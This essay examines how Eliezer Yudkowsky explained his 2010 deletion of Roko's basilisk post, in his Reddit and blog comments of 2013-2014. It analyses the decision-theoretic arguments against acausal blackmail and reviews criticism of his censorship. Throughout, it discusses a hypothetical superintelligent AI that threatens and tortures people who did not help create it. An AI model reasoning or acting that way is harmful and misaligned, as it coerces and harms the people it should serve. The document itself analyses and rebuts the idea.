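Yudkowsky has explained his reaction to Roko's post several times, mostly in comments on other people's sites. He denies ever believing in the basilisk, and most of his account matches what he wrote in 2010. He also admits he handled the affair badly, though the way he defended himself exasperated even some of his admirers.

### The Reddit thread of 2013

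On 5 February 2013, a date preserved on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, Yudkowsky posted "Official LW uncensored thread (on Reddit)". He was sending users to Reddit because the ban still applied on LessWrong. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* says he finally joined a discussion of the subject in that thread, two and a half years after deleting Roko's post. The article complains that he gave the basilisk an obscene new name and kept telling opponents that their arguments were flawed while refusing to say why, on the grounds that explaining might be dangerous.

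Yudkowsky had not explained his reasons, so even LessWrong users had to guess at them. Later that month the science fiction writer Charles Stross blogged about the basilisk, and an argument broke out in LessWrong's *Open thread, February 15-28, 2013* (2013). One user who defended the ban believed Yudkowsky considered the idea "not stupid, but a real hazard". A critic who contributed to RationalWiki's article understood him better. Trying to reassure frightened readers, the critic wrote that Yudkowsky did not think the idea feasible or important.

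### The explanations of 2014

Three days after Slate published its article in July 2014, Yudkowsky commented on the basilisk at the economics blog Marginal Revolution. As RationalWiki quotes him, he wrote that even if the whole idea were right in outline, a victim would have to know more technical details of the evil AI "than anyone on Earth including me knows". He compared the idea to the Necronomicon, the book of forbidden lore in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. He said a reader would need fairly detailed knowledge of the monster Cthulhu before Cthulhu tried to eat their soul.

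Yudkowsky gave a much longer explanation on Reddit in August 2014. That November, a user in the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment* was already praising him for admitting on Reddit that he had been wrong to delete the post. Readers may see the explanation misdated to 2015, the year LessWrong reprinted long extracts from it on its page about the basilisk.

In the August explanation, Yudkowsky wrote that he "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He had been shocked that Roko, who thought he had invented an idea that would cause AIs to torture anyone who had it, "had promptly posted it to the public Internet". Yudkowsky objected that Roko should not have shown people an idea he thought might hurt them, whether or not he was right. He compared publishing the idea to painting the deadly image on walls in "BLIT", where the good people try to erase the image.

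Yudkowsky said it was obvious to him that no AI following coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would torture people for having heard Roko's idea. He set that part aside as a distraction and thought instead about every similar scenario he could imagine. He considered this class of ideas potentially dangerous, and deleted the post because he was afraid "some unknown variant" of it might be a real hazard. He could see no benefit to anyone in reading about such ideas, so even a small chance of harm seemed reason enough to remove them.

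Yudkowsky most specifically regretted not making clear that yelling at Roko did not mean agreeing with him. He wrote that he had forgotten that other people were not professionals in the field. RationalWiki also quotes him, without a date, as calling the removal of the post "a huge mistake". But in August 2014 he still held the principle behind the removal, that experts should never discuss such hazards in public, even to explain why one of them fails, in case somebody found a way to repair it.

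Yudkowsky's bluntest denial probably dates from November 2014. RationalWiki gives no date for it, but a user in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* had read it minutes earlier, somewhere around the discussion of the comic. Yudkowsky wrote that a Friendly AI torturing people who did not help it exist "has probability ~0, nor did I ever say otherwise". He said he would have built a different AI if he had expected a particular design to behave that way, and asked, "What kind of monster or idiot do people take me for?"

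Roko had asked for a different design in July 2010. He and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should build an AI that tortures its lukewarm supporters, but they disagreed about whether CEV would produce one.

### Why he thinks the argument fails

Yudkowsky's most obvious objection is that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out its threat. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person's help is worth 10 to the AI and that punishing the person would leave it 1 worse off. Once the AI exists, the person has already given or withheld the help. Punishing someone who withheld it cannot recover the 10, so the AI only loses 1.

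Yudkowsky conceded that this does not settle the matter, because it relies on causal decision theory, and an agent following a rival theory, such as his own timeless decision theory (TDT), might carry out the threat. He acknowledged that his invention of TDT was "why this whole fiasco took place on LessWrong.com".

His next objection applies even if the AI can influence people in the past. What the AI wants is for people to believe the threat. Actually punishing anyone is an extra expense, so it would rather bluff. With the same invented figures, the AI's results depend on the sort of person it is trying to threaten:

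| The person | AI that would really punish | AI that only bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the threat without being able to check it, and helps | 10 | 10 |
| Can tell a real threat from a bluff, and helps only if it is real | 10 | 0 |
| Never gives in to threats | −1 | 0 |

The AI gains from really meaning its threat only if the person can tell that it does. To tell, the person would need reliable knowledge of how a machine that does not yet exist will decide. Yudkowsky pointed out that under TDT, even two players who both want to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma must know a lot about each other, or each will suspect the other of planning to defect. Two AIs might know each other that well. He thought no human could know an AI that well, even a person deliberately trying to get blackmailed, and he could not see why anyone would make the effort.

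A person who somehow had that knowledge could still refuse to give in. Against someone who never gives in, a policy of punishing loses 1 and a policy of not punishing loses nothing, so an AI that foresees the refusal has no reason to make the threat. The example understates the case against Roko's scenario because it counts only the resources used for punishment. According to LessWrong's page, Yudkowsky also objected that torture and blackmail are contrary to ordinary human values. An AI that shared those values would count the torture itself as a serious loss.

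Yudkowsky sometimes overstates the point about refusing blackmail. In the "~0" comment he wrote that decision theories like his "say that rational agents ignore blackmail threats". In 2010 he had admitted that nobody could yet prove this, and according to LessWrong's page, no formal proof settles whether, or in what circumstances, such theories would give in to blackmail. Nor has anyone formally defined the equilibrium without blackmail that he described to Roko. The page adds that a vulnerability to blackmail in TDT would suggest it was not the best theory. Resisting blackmail is a sensible standard for judging a theory, but setting that standard does not show that any existing theory meets it.

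He also said in August 2014 that he knew of other obstacles and was keeping them to himself in case his published reasoning had a flaw, so nobody else can assess them. The published obstacles make Roko's scenario very implausible, but they do not prove that every variant must fail, and Yudkowsky did not say that they did.

In a later comment, which LessWrong's page quotes without a date, Yudkowsky described how a person might refuse threats in practice. He was writing about commitment races, in which agents rush to bind themselves to a threat before their opponents do, and not about the basilisk. Suppose two players are dividing $10 and Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair, but the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then get slightly less than $5 on average (5/6 of $6 is $5), and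 so would gain nothing by demanding more than the fair amount.

This partly fills a gap in his 2010 comment, which did not explain how to recognise a threat. Here he compares the demand with a fair share and makes sure that no one gains by asking for more. People would still have to decide what is fair, which is easy with $10 and two players but much harder in most real disputes.

### Comparing his account with the 2010 comment

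In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong user recommended Yudkowsky's explanations to newcomers. A critic called XiXiDu replied that newcomers should read all of Yudkowsky's comments on the topic "in chronological order". This is good advice, because Yudkowsky wrote the fullest explanations four years after the event, when he had a reputation to defend.

Much of what Yudkowsky said in 2014 was already in his first reply to Roko in 2010. In that comment he advised ignoring acausal blackmail, doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger, and was plainly indignant that Roko had published the idea. By 2014 he no longer just doubted that anyone had the knowledge, but said that literally nobody on Earth did.

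Yudkowsky's claim that he disregarded CEV is about his private thoughts, so nobody can check it directly, but his 2010 wording supports it. He wrote about "distant" superintelligences in general and did not discuss whether CEV would punish donors, even though Roko's whole case was about that.

Yudkowsky's view that CEV was a red herring also helps explain why he thought the post could do nobody any good. It meant dismissing Roko's warning about a possible flaw in CEV, the one part of the post that might have justified publishing it.

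Yudkowsky concedes that his 2010 comment did not explicitly deny that Roko was right. But he did not invent that denial in response to Slate's article. A RationalWiki contributor wrote in February 2013, more than a year before the article, that Yudkowsky did not think the basilisk was feasible.

The two accounts differ most in how worried he seems. In 2014 he said that the probability of the basilisk being true was "irrelevant" to his decision, and that the possibility of Roko being right about CEV "never occurred to me for a fraction of a second". The phrase "a genuinely dangerous thought" in his 2010 comment and the word "hopefully" in his deletion notice suggest that he was more frightened at the time than he later made it sound. But he does admit that he feared some variant might work.

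In the 2014 passages that LessWrong's page reprints, Yudkowsky also barely mentions readers' distress, which is strange, because it was his best reason for removing the post.

### Criticism of how he handled the aftermath

Many LessWrong users accepted that Yudkowsky did not believe Roko but still thought he had made everything worse. One argued in the *Open thread, February 15-28, 2013* that he should have answered, "That's stupid. Here are ten reasons why." The same user thought that Yudkowsky had committed the sunk cost fallacy, which he often warned others about, by defending a bad decision with years of further bad decisions. The user estimated that 100,000 people would read Stross's post over the following year and conclude that LessWrong was ridiculous.

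The user also guessed that 98% of the site's members disagreed with the censorship. In a quick poll in the thread, about 30% favoured it, though the respondents were mainly people already interested in the dispute. Opinion on the site was probably more divided than the critics assumed.

Another commenter made the more serious charge that Yudkowsky's behaviour seemed to have caused "almost all of the trauma" in people who had come to this commenter for help with the basilisk. By this account, they took the idea seriously largely because he had reacted so drastically. If so, the ban, which he had justified partly by the harm to readers, was causing some of that harm. The RationalWiki contributor reported meeting people who were afraid for the same reason.

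Yudkowsky went on removing people after Slate's article appeared. In November 2014 a user complained in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* that several members of the LessWrong Facebook group had been expelled without warning a few months earlier. Some of them, including the user, had taken part in threads about the article. Yudkowsky replied that he had been trying to remove everyone who made stupid comments, and that people mocking the basilisk were only one part of this but "a perfectly legitimate target". Another expelled member had spent months wondering what he had done wrong, and asked whether he could atone and rejoin. Even if Yudkowsky had applied the same standard to everyone, he had again removed people who were discussing the basilisk without telling them why.

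His quarrel with RationalWiki peaked in the same month, when he responded to the xkcd comic with a long attack on the site on Reddit's xkcd forum. The moderators deleted it under a rule about being nice. They pointed out that the comic had not mentioned RationalWiki and told him not to bring his "personal vendetta" there. An edited version of his comment later reappeared. Alexander Wales, a LessWrong user, said that twelve paragraphs about a website nobody had brought up were "not an optimal damage control strategy".

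A commenter called V_V thought Yudkowsky was not entitled to complain about RationalWiki, since his own ban had left people to learn about the basilisk there. Another user answered that someone who helps cause a problem still has a right to object to it. Both have a point, since the ban helped RationalWiki's errors to spread but did not excuse them. The errors may not have been malicious. In February 2013 the RationalWiki contributor called the article "still terrible" and said the hardest part was stopping readers from taking the basilisk to mean "serve the AI God or go to Hell".

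Other users objected mainly to his tone. One wrote a cheerful sample apology in which Yudkowsky would admit that he and everyone else had overreacted, and say that he "didn't take the whole basilisk thing seriously". It would have been better received than his angry replies, but it was less truthful than his own account, since he had taken some possible variant seriously enough to ban the subject. Another user doubted that any reply would work, because people would accuse Yudkowsky of hiding something if he kept quiet and of not being sorry if he joked. A third proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for his Institute.

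Critics still brought up the basilisk when Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025. A hostile review in the New Statesman (2025) described the basilisk as "a concept that originated on Yudkowsky's forum Less Wrong". That is accurate, and it doesn't attribute the argument or a belief in it to Yudkowsky. But the reviewer mentioned it while arguing that he is not "a serious person", and a reader unaware that he had rejected the idea could easily count it against him.
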